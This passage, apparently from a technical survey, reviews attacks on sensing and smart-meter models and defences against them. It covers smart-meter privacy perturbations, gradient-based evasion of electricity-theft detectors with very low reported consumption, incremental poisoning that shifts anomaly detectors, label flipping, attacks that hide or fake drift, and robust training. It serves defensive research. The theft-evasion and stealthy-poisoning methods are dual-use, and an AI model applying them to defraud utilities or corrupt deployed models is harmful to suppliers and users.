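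A large error can also give little privacy. For the REDD washing machine, the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 895 W, barely above the mean absolute error of 882 W, so the model was overestimating by a nearly constant amount. An observer could subtract about 880 W and still see roughly when the machine ran. The REDD dishwasher had the smallest increase in error, 6 W, but its correlation fell to almost zero, which protects the household's routine much better.

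The search probably missed stronger perturbations. On REDD, the average error was 175 W without the zero-sum rule and 250 W with it, even though the search without the rule could have chosen any perturbation the rule allows.

He and colleagues also tested perturbations made with one sequence-to-sequence model on four other models and reported the results for the refrigerator. On REDD, the other models' errors rose from 29–32 W to 65–81 W, and their correlations fell from about 0.8 to about zero. The perturbations affected these models less on UK-DALE, where correlations fell from 0.49–0.64 to 0.27–0.36.

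All these models were trained on ordinary readings. A tester should also try a model retrained on protected readings, as in the case of the phone that disturbs its own sensors.

Two other problems would arise in a real home. The method computes a separate perturbation for each appliance, but a meter can report only one altered total, so a tester should measure how well a single perturbation hides all the appliances at once. The method also needs a complete window of about 20 minutes of readings, so the meter would have to delay its reports or predict what the household will do next.

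### Zero energy, smaller bill

A perturbation that sums to zero keeps the bill right only if the price stays the same. Suppose electricity costs 10p per kWh at night and 30p in the evening. If the meter adds 0.2 kWh to the night's readings and removes 0.2 kWh from the evening's, the total energy is unchanged but the bill changes by

0.2 × 10p − 0.2 × 30p = −4p

Doing this every day would save the customer £14.60 a year at the supplier's expense.

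The possible error depends on the period over which the changes must sum to zero. The abstract by He and colleagues refers to a billing period, but their formulas apply the rule to each window. Over a billing period, moving 0.2 kWh is easy because it only requires lowering the readings by 60 W for 3 hours and 20 minutes. A 20-minute window that spans a price change has at most ten minutes on its shorter side, so moving 0.2 kWh would require an average change of at least 1,200 W on that side. With a limit of 60 W, the window could move at most 0.01 kWh and change the bill by 0.2p.

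He and colleagues say their method keeps billing precise even when prices vary. This is nearly true when the rule is applied to each window, and it would be exactly true if the software started a new window whenever the price changed. The software must also avoid negative readings without breaking the rule. If a home is using 30 W and the perturbation calls for a 60 W reduction, reporting zero instead of −30 W adds 30 W to the total.

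### Changing the real load with a battery

ADV-NILM changes the reported reading but not the power the home draws. To use it, a household would need access to the meter's software, which the energy company normally controls, and anyone measuring the supply cable would still see the real consumption. The household could instead change the load itself, using a battery or an appliance with flexible timing, such as a water heater. Like GRAW, the router that hides movement from Wi-Fi sensors, this approach changes the signal before the observer measures it.

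The bill is then correct by construction. A battery that charges with 0.2 kWh at 10p per kWh and supplies it to the home when the price is 30p also saves 4p, ignoring losses. But this saving is legitimate, because the household did buy the electricity at the lower price.

Zhang and Mustafa (2026), in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, use a battery to imitate appliances. Their system works in four steps:

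1. The researchers extract ten consumption patterns from real appliances, including kettles, toasters and dishwashers. Each lasts 5 to 35 minutes.
2. They train a network, the probe, to reproduce ordinary household readings.
3. A controller learns by reinforcement learning when to play each pattern. It earns a reward when the altered readings make the probe's reconstruction worse.
4. In use, the battery either charges in the chosen pattern, which looks like an appliance switching on, or discharges in that pattern, which lowers the total. It stops if it reaches a limit on power, charge or daily use.

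The controller has no access to the observer's disaggregation model. In simulations against six such models, using one test day per dataset, the battery cut F1 scores by 79% on UK-DALE and 80% on REDD. On other UK-DALE days and in other homes, the reduction ranged from 32% to 94%. On a winter Friday, the average F1 score fell only from 0.69 to 0.36, so the observer could still have learned something about the household's day.

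The protection depends strongly on battery size. The 8 kWh battery used in the main tests reduced F1 on UK-DALE by 79%. A 2 kWh battery lowered that reduction to 33%, while a 12 kWh battery raised it only to 83%. The daily limit on charging and discharging had an even stronger effect. Lowering it from 8 kWh to 2 kWh cut the F1 reduction to 24%.

The simulated battery also saved more money than it cost in wear, because it charged when electricity was cheap. However, Zhang and Mustafa assumed that it lost no energy, and the result covers only one day. A tester should check that the battery ends the day as full as it began, because if it ends emptier, the saving includes electricity bought earlier.

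The paper does not test an observer who adapts to the battery, leaving this for future work. Because the battery repeats the same ten patterns, a privacy test should include a model trained on masked readings, using separate meters to provide the correct answers.

### Evading theft detection

Theft detection is a classification task, so an attack either evades the detector or fails. The customer alters the meter's reports, and the energy company's model labels each day's readings as normal or theft. In *SearchFromFree*, Li, Yang and Sun (2020) define the customer's goal as

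minimise Σ a_t, with the detector's answer "normal" and every a_t ≥ 0

where a_t is the reported consumption. Most evasion attacks try to stay close to the original input, but a thief has no reason to do so and wants the smallest total that the detector will accept. The search starts with random readings near zero and uses gradients to raise or lower them until a surrogate labels the day as normal.

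Li and colleagues used half-hourly data from an Irish trial with over 5,000 customers. Because they had no records of real theft, they simulated six types of theft by altering the data, for instance by multiplying every reading by the same fraction. Real consumption averaged 32.05 kWh a day.

| Type of detector | Thefts detected, white-box | Consumption reported | Thefts detected, black-box | Consumption reported |
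|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0% | 0.76 kWh | 0% | 0.75 kWh |
| Convolutional network | 0.2% | 0.18 kWh | 31% | 1.59 kWh |
| Recurrent network | 0.5% | 0.17 kWh | 21% | 0.28 kWh |

A thief who simply scaled down every reading had to report more than 20 kWh to evade detection at least 65% of the time. The black-box attacks were somewhat easier because each surrogate was the same type of network as its target and was trained on data from the same Irish trial.

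The reported totals are so low that other checks might catch them. A report of 0.28 kWh a day averages 12 W, less than many refrigerators use. A company could inspect homes whose consumption suddenly drops that far, but some of the owners would just be on holiday. The detectors already produce many false alarms. The recurrent network wrongly flagged 2.58% of normal days, which would mean 2,580 false alarms a day for a company with 100,000 honest customers.

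*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020), an extended version of the study, tests distillation as a defense. Distillation trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of on plain labels. It helped the feed-forward and convolutional networks most, but the iterative black-box attack still evaded the recurrent network about 70% of the time while reporting under 4 kWh.

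Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin present a stronger defence in *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids* and report results for three attacks. Their detector passes the readings through an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct normal consumption, then through a recurrent network and a feed-forward network. They tested it on a mixture of simple thefts and thefts altered to evade detection. When the altered thefts made up 15% of the test data, the strongest attack reduced the full detector's detection rate from 95.7% to 90.1%, and the rate for the autoencoder alone from 94.1% to 76.7%.

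These rates include the simple thefts, so they overstate how well the defence works against evasion. If half the original test records were thefts, the combined detector caught roughly three quarters of the altered thefts and the autoencoder caught about 30%. These estimates are rough because the set-up may differ from its description. The combined detector's false alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 7.9%, which is unexpected because adding altered thefts to a test cannot change how a fixed detector labels honest customers.

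The attacks also had different aims. Takiddin and colleagues made small changes to readings and gave an average theft of 5 kWh a day as an example, whereas Li and colleagues' attack hid over 30 kWh. The combined detector still needs to be tested on readings that start near zero.

*XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* (2024) proposes a detector that learns from explanations of how much each reading contributed to a model's output. It resisted five black-box attacks, but the attacker did not know that the defence used explanations. Many defences for power systems have a similar limitation. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), they mainly resist attack patterns researchers have already seen, not attacks designed to beat the deployed detector.

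### Comparing meters with the grid

An energy company can also compare customers' reports with the electricity it supplied. Suppose 20 homes share a transformer and each uses 32 kWh a day, for a total of 640 kWh. If one home reports only 1 kWh, a meter at the transformer will record 31 kWh more than the homes reported, a gap of about 5%. Even if the false readings deceive the detector, the gap will remain unless the thief adds the missing energy to a neighbour's bill. The company still has to allow for losses in the cables and work out which home is responsible.

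*Spatio-Temporal Grid Intelligence* (2026) criticises detectors that use only consumption data and adds information about how the grid is connected. *EnThM* (2026) proposes checking meter data at several levels and notes that an earlier design with two sets of meters was too expensive to be practical.

Comparing daily totals would miss theft that changes only the timing of the readings. One of the six simulated thefts reverses the order of the day's readings, so high consumption appears when electricity is cheap. The total stays the same and the bill falls, as in the 4p example. *Deep Learning for Intelligent Demand Response and Smart Grids* (2021) describes a "hidden electricity theft" attack that exploits varying prices while avoiding existing detectors. To catch such thefts, the company has to compare totals for each price period.

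This comparison also distinguishes battery masking from altered reports. A battery changes the load at the transformer and at the home's meter by the same amount, so the two readings still match. ADV-NILM makes them differ from moment to moment, but the differences cancel over each window. A company that allowed ADV-NILM could compare totals over whole windows, as long as no window crossed a price change.

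## Protecting training data while conditions change

A model that keeps learning from its users' data seldom has anything like the meter at the transformer that an energy company can use to check its customers' readings. Lagesse and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that existing filters remove data that differ from what the model has already learned, so they can also reject data that reflect genuine changes in a user's body or habits.

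### A filter that rejects a limp

The filter they criticise, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), comes from research on email spam. It has four steps:

1. The developer keeps a trusted test set whose labels somebody has checked.
2. The system trains one model without the new example and one with it.
3. It tests both models on the trusted set.
4. It discards the new example if the second model does worse.

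Suppose a phone distinguishes walking from standing by how much the vertical acceleration swings in each window. The swing averages 1.0 g when the user walks and 0.2 g when she stands, so the model puts the boundary halfway, at 0.6 g. She then injures her knee and starts to limp, which reduces the swing to 0.5 g, and the model labels her walking as standing. She corrects 50 of these windows to "walking". If the model had originally learned from 50 walking windows, the corrections would lower the walking average to 0.75 g and the boundary to 0.475 g, and the model would recognise the limp as walking.

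The trusted set dates from before the injury. It holds 50 walking and 50 standing windows, and in four of the standing windows she was fidgeting, with a swing of just over 0.5 g.

| Test data | Accuracy without the corrections | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted set from before the injury | 100% | 96% |
| Today's data, 50 limping and 50 standing windows | 50% | 96% |

RONI evaluates corrections using only the trusted set, so it rejects ones that would nearly double the model's accuracy for this user. A filter cannot avoid this mistake by examining the corrections more closely, because an attacker could record 50 windows of fidgeting, label them "walking" and submit data and labels identical to the user's.

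A new trusted recording would solve the problem, but someone has to notice that the old one is out of date and supervise the new one.

RONI can also accept data that it should reject. A single window of limping data moves the average for walking by only 0.01 g and the boundary by half that, which probably changes no label in the trusted set. If the filter checks examples one at a time, an attacker can get many harmful examples past it because each has little effect alone.

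### Poisoning in small steps

Lagesse and colleagues cite earlier work on "boiling frog" attacks, in which the attacker's first aim is to avoid detection and the second is to change the model. A detector of unusual data shows how this works. It stores the centre c of the normal data and accepts a new point x if x lies within a distance r of the centre. After accepting a point, it updates the centre:

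new c = c + (x − c) / 100

The attacker sends a point at the edge of the accepted region, at distance r from the centre. The centre moves by r/100, and the region moves with it. The attacker then sends a point at the new edge. After 100 such points, the centre has moved by r, the full acceptance radius, although every point satisfied the detector's rule.

The attack takes longer if the detector averages every point it has accepted, because each new point then moves the average less. The last column of the table is for a detector that starts with 100 honest points.

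| Shift of the centre | Attack points if each counts for 1/100 | Attack points if the detector averages everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 100 | About 173 |
| 2 radii | 200 | About 642 |
| 5 radii | 500 | About 14,800 |

Discarding old training data from a gait detector helps an attacker, as it does with a transition table, but a detector that keeps all its old data adapts slowly when a user really does develop a limp.

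Honest data push back. If the attacker supplies a share s of the accepted points and the honest points all lie at the old centre, the attack stalls at a distance d where the two effects balance:

s·r = (1 − s)·d, so d = s·r / (1 − s)

An attacker who controls 10% of the points can move the centre by only 0.11 r, and one who controls 20% can move it by 0.25 r. An attacker with half the points can move it by the full radius r, and the detector then starts rejecting honest data. Real data are spread out, so the detector would reject some honest points sooner, which helps the attacker. A shared model therefore has some protection, as pooled trip records do. But if a model learns from one person's watch, whoever controls the watch supplies all its data.

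Most research on poisoning concerned models that train once on a fixed dataset, according to *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), and little was known about models that update as data arrive. Burkard and Lagesse, two members of the team that criticised RONI, studied this second case in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* (2017). They examined how a targeted attack on a support vector machine affected the usual measures of performance, and proposed a new measure for detecting such attacks in progress. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. The usual measures can easily fail to reveal a targeted attack. If one window in 10,000 contains a fall, a model that learns to miss every fall loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

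### Testing the people who supply the data

Lagesse and colleagues propose checking the sources of data as well as the data. They adapt a method from AREX, an earlier system for sharing resources between mobile devices. Now and then the system sends a contributor a test query, a request to which it already has the right answer. The contributor should not be able to tell a test from an ordinary request.

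| The contributor sends | If the system trains on the data | If the request was a test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest data | The system gains B_ben | Neither side gains or loses |
| Poisoned data | The system loses C_vic and the attacker gains B_mal | The attacker loses C_disc |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If both sides mix their two options, each must be indifferent between them, since otherwise it would always choose the better one. Suppose the system makes a share t of its requests tests. Poisoning then earns the attacker (1 − t)·B_mal − t·C_disc on average, and honesty earns nothing. The two are equal when

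t = B_mal / (B_mal + C_disc)

Now suppose the attacker poisons a share a of the data. Training on the data earns the system (1 − a)·B_ben − a·C_vic, and testing earns nothing. These are equal when

a = B_ben / (B_ben + C_vic)

The paper prints the same two fractions but appears to have swapped their symbols. In its text, p is the attack rate and q is the test query rate, but its formula for p gives the testing rate derived above and its formula for q gives the attack rate. Under the printed formulas, the system would send fewer tests as poisoned data became more harmful, which makes no sense. One sentence in the paper, in which the attacker adapts the attack rate to q, fits the corrected reading.

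Suppose a manufacturer gains 1 from an honest batch of data and loses 19 from a poisoned one. The attacker gains 1 from a poisoned batch and loses 4 when caught. The second and third changes in the table extend the paper's formulas.

| Situation | Share of requests that are tests | Share of batches that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 20% | 5% |
| New accounts are cheap, so being caught costs only 0.25 | 80% | 5% |
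| A test catches only half of poisoned batches | 33% | 5% |
| Each test costs the manufacturer 1 | 20% | 10% |

The scheme works worst when accounts are cheap, because four out of five requests then bring in no new data. The cost of testing also matters. Lagesse and colleagues list the cost of obtaining the right answers in their model, but their two formulas have no separate term for it.

The equilibrium is also a poor result for the manufacturer. Out of 100 batches used for training, the 95 honest ones add 95 to its payoff and the five poisoned ones subtract 95, so the manufacturer gains nothing. It would do better to announce a testing rate of 21%. An attacker would then lose an average of 0.05 per poisoned batch, so a rational attacker would stop, and 79% of requests would yield honest data. This works only if attackers believe the announcement and care about being caught.

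The paper describes the design and a software framework for comparing defences, but it reports no experiments. The hardest part to build would be a supply of test queries with known answers. An operator of a location database can install access points at known places and ask passing phones what they detect. A company that pays people to label recordings can slip in recordings whose labels it has already checked. But a manufacturer cannot know whether a stranger was walking or standing at home, and a stranger asked to walk in front of a camera knows that it is a test. Nobody else knows in advance how the woman with the injured knee walks, so test queries work least well when a change is specific to one person.

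### False drift and hidden drift

Many systems that learn from data streams use a drift detector to decide when to retrain. A typical detector monitors the model's errors or the statistics of the data. At a first threshold, it issues a warning, and the system starts storing recent data and training a replacement model on them. At a second threshold, the replacement takes over. An attacker who can trigger both thresholds with false data makes the system replace a good model with one trained on those data. Cloned phones produced this kind of false drift signal in the simulated 5G network.

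*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts individual records, which mostly makes it harder for the model to adapt to a genuine change. In a concept-based attack, the attacker sends a group of false records that resemble one another, as records of a real new activity would. These records can cause a false alarm and are hard for outlier filters to catch. Either attack can also waste the time of people who label data, because the false records look new and worth checking.

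One drift detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that learns to reconstruct the data it was trained on. It measures how badly the network reconstructs each new batch of 25 to 100 records and tracks the trend in this error. The detector signals drift when the trend in one batch does not help to predict the trend in the next. Two additions limit poisoning of the detector itself. One reduces the influence of extreme records during training, and the other switches off inputs that look like noise.

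The researchers compared their detector with five existing ones on 12 data streams, including one of 2.3 million records from sensors in an Intel laboratory. They flipped 5–25% of the labels at random, or inserted 10–100 artificial groups of 250 records each. On the laboratory stream, their detector scored 0.69 against label flips, while the others scored 0.41–0.49. Against artificial groups, it scored 0.65 and the others scored 0.24–0.32.

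These scores are hard to interpret. Korycki and Krawczyk define the score as the share of performance lost, so a higher number should be worse, yet they treat higher as better. Their formula for the average also divides by the number of attack levels after applying weights that already sum to one, so with five levels it cannot exceed 0.2. The classifier paired with their detector showed no sharp decline in accuracy even with a quarter of the labels flipped, which supports the ranking but leaves the size of the advantage uncertain.

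The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data, while genuine drift becomes increasingly common. A patient attacker can break this assumption by slowly adding more poisoned data. A harmless but temporary change, such as a limp that lasts two weeks, can break it too.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, study drift that an attacker causes by changing inputs to evade a deployed model. They identify three properties of this drift: it affects only malicious records, depends on the deployed model, and makes that model worse. In tests on cybersecurity data, their framework detected such drift while needing labels for less than 6% of records on average. The first property could help an energy company detect theft, but it is of little use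 in activity recognition, which has no class of malicious records. Sethi and Kantardzic also warn that if an attacker must copy legitimate data perfectly to evade the model, retraining cannot then separate the malicious records from the legitimate ones. A defender may therefore prefer a model that is slightly easier to evade if the attacks remain recognisable.

An attacker may instead want to hide a change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved when this is possible for detectors that compare two windows of data. Even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of difference, such a detector misses a change if the two windows in every pair it compares have the same average distribution.

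| Reference data | Changes that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| The window just before the current one, of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window |
| A fixed window from the start | A pattern that repeats once per current window and has the same average as the reference |
| All data since the start | Changes within the initial reference period, if the data afterwards stay constant at the right average |

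Suppose a detector compares the last 24 hours with a fixed reference week in which half of all walking, at every hour, was slow. An attacker supplies only slow walking in the mornings and only fast walking in the evenings, in equal amounts. Every 24-hour window is still half slow, so the detector raises no alarm. But a model that retrains at noon on the morning's data learns only from slow walking. The attacker cannot use this method to introduce anything absent from the reference week, because any amount of it would change the 24-hour average.

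The attacker also has to know the window lengths. In the experiments, a detector with a reference window of 100 records missed a periodic change that one with 150 records detected clearly. Running detectors with several window lengths therefore helps, because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Detectors that look for change inside a single window do not have this weakness.

Hinder and colleagues also used the blind spot when looking for leaks in a water network. One-day windows flagged weekends, while one-week windows ignored the weekly routine and mainly flagged the leak. A home sensor with one-week windows could likewise ignore its owner's weekends, but it would also miss an attack that repeated every week.

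### Flipped labels in wearable and radar data

Sensing researchers have mostly studied a simpler attack, in which the attacker leaves the readings alone and changes their labels. Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues tested this attack on phone recordings of 30 volunteers doing six activities (*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, 2022). They replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and trained four kinds of model. To repair the data, they set aside a trusted part of the training set and gave each suspect recording the most common label among its nine nearest trusted recordings.

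| Labels flipped | Neural network | Neural network after repair | Random forest | Random forest after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | – | 92% | – |
| 5% | 77% | 93% | 84% | 92% |
| 15% | 39% | 91% | 56% | 89% |
| 30% | 19% | 89% | 27% | 88% |

The damage is surprisingly large. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, should usually still identify the right activity when 30% of labels are flipped at random, because 70% of each activity's recordings keep the correct label and each of the five wrong labels gets only about 6%. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on these figures.

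The repair may also work less well in practice than it did in the experiments. As described, it replaces every incoming label, ignoring the one the contributor supplied. Accuracy should then be the same however many labels the attacker flips, but it falls slowly as the share of flipped labels rises. This suggests that the researchers repaired only the labels they had flipped, which a real operator could not identify. If the operator replaced every label, contributors' labels would add nothing to the trusted set. The woman's limp would get the label of the nearest recording from before her injury, probably "standing", so this repair has the same flaw as RONI.

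Singha and colleagues developed a defence that needs no trusted dataset. They used 10,650 millimetre-wave radar recordings of 25 people making six hand gestures in six rooms. The gestures form pairs with similar paths, such as push and pull. They flipped labels in three ways: at random, between gestures with similar paths, and between gestures with different paths. They trained on recordings from four rooms and tested on recordings from another.

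The main model used supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to recordings with the same label and different features to recordings with different labels. It reached 97.92% accuracy on clean data, compared with 96.43% for ordinary training. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, both fell to about 70%, and contrastive learning lost accuracy faster because each false label produces many false pairs.

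The defence works in four steps:

1. The network first learns features from the recordings without using their labels.
2. For each recording, the software finds the 250 others with the most similar features and notes their most common label.
3. It selects recordings whose own label agrees well with those of their neighbours, and then pairs of similar recordings.
4. It trains the network on these pairs and the final classifier on the selected recordings.

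The defended model stayed above 90% accuracy against all three attacks with 40% of the labels flipped, and against random flips even at 80%. The second result is plausible because, with 80% random flips, the right label still has 20% of the recordings and each of the five wrong ones has 16%. An attacker who always flips "push" to "pull" needs to flip only a little over half of the push recordings to make "pull" their most common label. In the experiments, consistent flips did harm the defended model more than random ones.

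The vote is a problem for users whose way of moving changes. If a new gait resembles standing, and all its other neighbours are labelled "standing", it needs more than about 125 recordings to win a vote among 250. Until then, the defence may discard the user's corrections as errors, even if they are all correct. The defended model was slightly more accurate than the others on clean data, at 98.78%, but the researchers did not report a test with training data that included a genuine new way of moving.

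In a test without an attack, the contrastive model's accuracy fell to 67.75% when people stood far to one side of the radar, at angles absent from the training data. Flipping a fifth of the labels had a similar effect, so an operator who saw only the accuracy figure could not tell whether the labels had been flipped or the conditions had changed.

An attacker can poison a model that estimates quantities, such as watts or metres, with smaller changes than flipping a label. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection. It got past existing defences without being tailored to any of them, and some defences left the model worse off than no defence. Many of these defences need to know what share of the data is poisoned, and a wrong estimate makes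 them discard good data or keep bad data. The researchers point out that sensors of the same make share the same flaws, so an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise many with little extra effort, and can then poison more records while changing each one less. Their defence, BayesClean, assesses each record using the uncertainty of the model's prediction for it. It improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and the number of poisoned records was large.

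### Asking a language model to check the labels

*Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* tests whether a large language model can find and correct flipped labels. Each prompt gives the model a series of readings and its label, tells it to act as an expert and reason step by step, and asks whether the label fits. If the answer is no, the model suggests another label. The researchers tried this on three public datasets, MotionSense, HHAR and WISDM, with 30 combinations of true and false label in each.

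| Model | Flipped labels detected, no examples given | Detected labels corrected, no examples given | Detected labels corrected, one example per activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83–97% | 13–28% | 93–100% |
| GPT-4 | 97–100% | 83–97% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90–97% | 16–32% | 100% |

With three examples per activity, all three models detected and corrected every flipped label. The reported scores with one example per activity are slightly too high, because the paper's list of cases shows GPT-4 and Gemini wrongly relabeling one "upstairs" recording as "walking".

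The larger problem is that the researchers gave the models only flipped labels, so a program that answered "poisoned" every time would have scored 100% for detection. Suppose a checker catches every flipped label but also wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 1% of 10,000 labels are flipped, it flags 100 flipped labels and 990 correct ones. Rewriting them all may add more errors than it removes. Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may correct labels better, but researchers would still need to measure their false alarm rate.

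The paper presents the method as an alternative to large trusted datasets. The examples in the prompt are also trusted data, but the method needs very few. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 40,915 labelled readings per activity was at least 99% accurate for every activity and took about 0.02 seconds to return a result. A company with that much trusted data has little reason to use a language model. Using one also means sending it the readings, usually to another company's computers. Checking every two-second window would take 43,200 requests a day.

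However, a language model can use information that a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot. If the prompt mentioned the knee injury, the model might accept a weak swing as walking. The study did not test this, and an attacker who could edit the prompt could invent an injury.

### Poisoning through updates and through use

In federated learning, each person's phone trains a copy of the model on its own sensor readings and sends only the changes in the model to a server, which combines them into a shared model. The server never receives the readings, so it cannot compare them with trusted recordings, and a dishonest participant can send any change they like.

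Suppose 99 phones each send an update that would raise one of the model's parameters by 0.1, and an attacker's phone sends one that would lower it by 50. If the server averages the updates, the parameter falls by about 0.4, so one phone has reversed the result. If the server takes the median, the parameter rises by 0.1 and the attack fails. But taking the median would also suppress updates from ten honest users with limps who needed the parameter to fall by 0.3. RONI could be applied to updates as well as examples, but it would reject those users' updates for the same reason as before.

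There is little evidence from sensing. The language-model study's review of earlier work mentions one paper that extends label flipping to federated learning on wearables. The review gives more detail on a federated attack by Gupta and colleagues, in which a malicious phone trains to increase the model's error instead of reducing it. But the tests of that attack used three image datasets.

A model can also adjust itself to unlabelled data while in use, which researchers call test-time adaptation. An attacker can then influence the model without access to labels or training files. Suppose the phone in the walking example tracks the average swing over the last 20 windows and subtracts any recent rise, to compensate for a loose pocket. If an attacker adds 2 g of swing to five of those windows, the average rises by 0.5 g. The phone subtracts this from the next genuine walking window, which falls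 from 1.0 g to 0.5 g and is misclassified as "standing".

With two-second windows, this error disappears within 40 seconds of the last disturbance. It could last much longer if the model also retrained on its own predictions, because each wrong label would make the next more likely. Five disturbed windows out of 20 would shift a median far less than an average. The label-flipping studies altered stored labels before training, so they don't show how well such an attack would work on a real phone or watch.

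### Evidence from outside the data

A user's limp and an attack can produce identical records, so the operator needs information that the records do not contain, such as where they came from. A 2017 method by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, listed on the CPS-VO research portal, uses each record's origin and processing history to identify poisoned data. It has one version for partly trusted data and another for data that nobody has checked. According to the abstract, it detected more poisoned data than existing methods. It depends on origin information that an attacker cannot alter.

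Knowing where data came from helps an operator work out why it changed, because different causes affect different groups of devices. A limp changes the data from one person's phone and watch on the same day. A faulty software update changes the data from every phone of one model. An attacker with many fake accounts may change the data from accounts opened in the same week. The operator can look for these patterns without deciding whether any single record is false.

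Other evidence has to come from a person or another device.

| Change in the data | Evidence that could explain it | Who could fake the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A new way of walking | A filmed walk with the same phone, supervised by a physiotherapist | The physiotherapist, or anyone who can replace the recording |
| Wi-Fi signals that no longer match the survey | A maintenance record and new measurements | A technician, or an intruder who can edit the records |
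| A new destination after work | A question to the user on another device | Anyone who controls both devices |
| A new pattern of electricity use | A meter on the new appliance's plug | The customer |

Evidence corroborating sensor readings is most useful when an attacker would need separate access to fake it. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling the phone and an independent 10% chance of controlling the physiotherapist's records, the chance of controlling both is 1%. A calendar entry on the same phone adds almost no protection, since malware that can alter the sensor readings may be able to edit the calendar too.

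Even when a change in the data has a known explanation, some of the new records may be false. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that an attacker can add false data during genuine drift, when the operator expects the data to look different. A doctor's note confirms that the woman injured her knee, but not which of the new recordings are of her limp. A supervised recording of her walking can help identify them and also gives RONI an up-to-date test set.

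## Choosing defences for the deployed system

Filters and trusted recordings protect the next version of a model, but they don't stop false readings from reaching the current one, such as a replayed frame of an empty room while the 84-year-old man with the radar fall detector is lying on the floor. The right defence depends on the attacker's access. If a carer has turned the radar to face the wall, training the model to resist perturbations doesn't help, because nobody has altered the readings. Bolting the radar in place would make it harder to turn, but wouldn't stop malware from editing frames on the hub.

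### Training against small changes

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful input changes within a size limit and trains the model to withstand them. It suits systems whose attackers cannot exceed that limit. With ten gradient steps per search, training takes roughly 11 times as long. The finished model runs no slower, but it may be less accurate on ordinary data, and larger changes can defeat it. In the University College London benchmark, changes about three times as large as those used in training cut one such model's accuracy to 9.0%.

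Yang, Zou and Xie (2022), in *SecureSense*, trained Wi-Fi activity recognisers to make consistent predictions. Each training round uses three versions of a recording: the original, a copy with random noise and a copy altered by a one-step gradient attack. The model computes a set of probabilities pᵢ for each version, and p̄ is their average. Training then solves

min over θ of [ L(θ, x, y) + ⅓·Σ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄) ]

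where L is the model's ordinary loss on the original recording and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model must choose between "fall" and "walk", and gives "fall" 90% for the original, 90% for the noisy copy and 30% for the attacked one. The average is 70% and the penalty is about 0.19. If all three were 90%, the penalty would be zero. It would also be zero if all three were 10%, so the first term is still needed to teach the model the right answer.

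Yang and colleagues used two shop-bought routers to record six activities, including falls, in a laboratory. The table compares their method with the version of adversarial training that did best against one-step attacks, and with Defense-GAN, which uses a generative network to remove the attacker's changes from the input.

| Attack size ε | No defence | Adversarial training | Defense-GAN | SecureSense |
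|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| 0.1 | 35.6% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 78.8% | 86.7% | 92.4% |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 58.3% | 81.1% | 80.3% |

SecureSense takes about three times as long to train as an ordinary model and adds no computation once deployed. It also helped when the attacker altered data from only one antenna. When the task was to identify 12 people by their gait, the largest such attack cut the undefended model's accuracy to 49.5%, compared with 82.4% for the model trained with SecureSense.

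These tests used only one-step attacks, random noise and a combination of the two. Iterative attacks were far more successful than one-step ones on the MHEALTH wearable data, so SecureSense could do much worse against a stronger attacker. Accuracy also rose from 81.4% to 84.5% when Yang and colleagues raised the combined attack from its second-highest level to its highest, which suggests that the attack did not make the most harmful changes.

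The comparison with adversarial training is also uncertain. A model trained on clean data and data altered by a one-step attack averaged 83.4% against attacks of fixed sizes, but 43.3% against attacks of random sizes. A model trained on clean and noisy data rose from 33.1% to 84.1%. Either the training was unstable or one of the tables has its labels swapped.

Neither method prepares a model for a new room or a new way of walking. Updating the model with only ordinary new recordings may also undo the hardening, so the manufacturer should include attacked copies of recordings in the training data for every update and repeat the attack tests.

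### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which returns the most common label among many noisy copies of a window, gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with a total length below R can alter that label, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of how often noisy copies get the winning label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. An attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies, in the worst case straight towards the boundary between two labels. Once the change reaches size R, only half of the copies may still get the winning label.

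If σ = 0.1 g and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.128 g. This is the length of the change to the whole window, so for the 384-number accelerometer window it allows only

0.128 / √384 ≈ 0.0065 g

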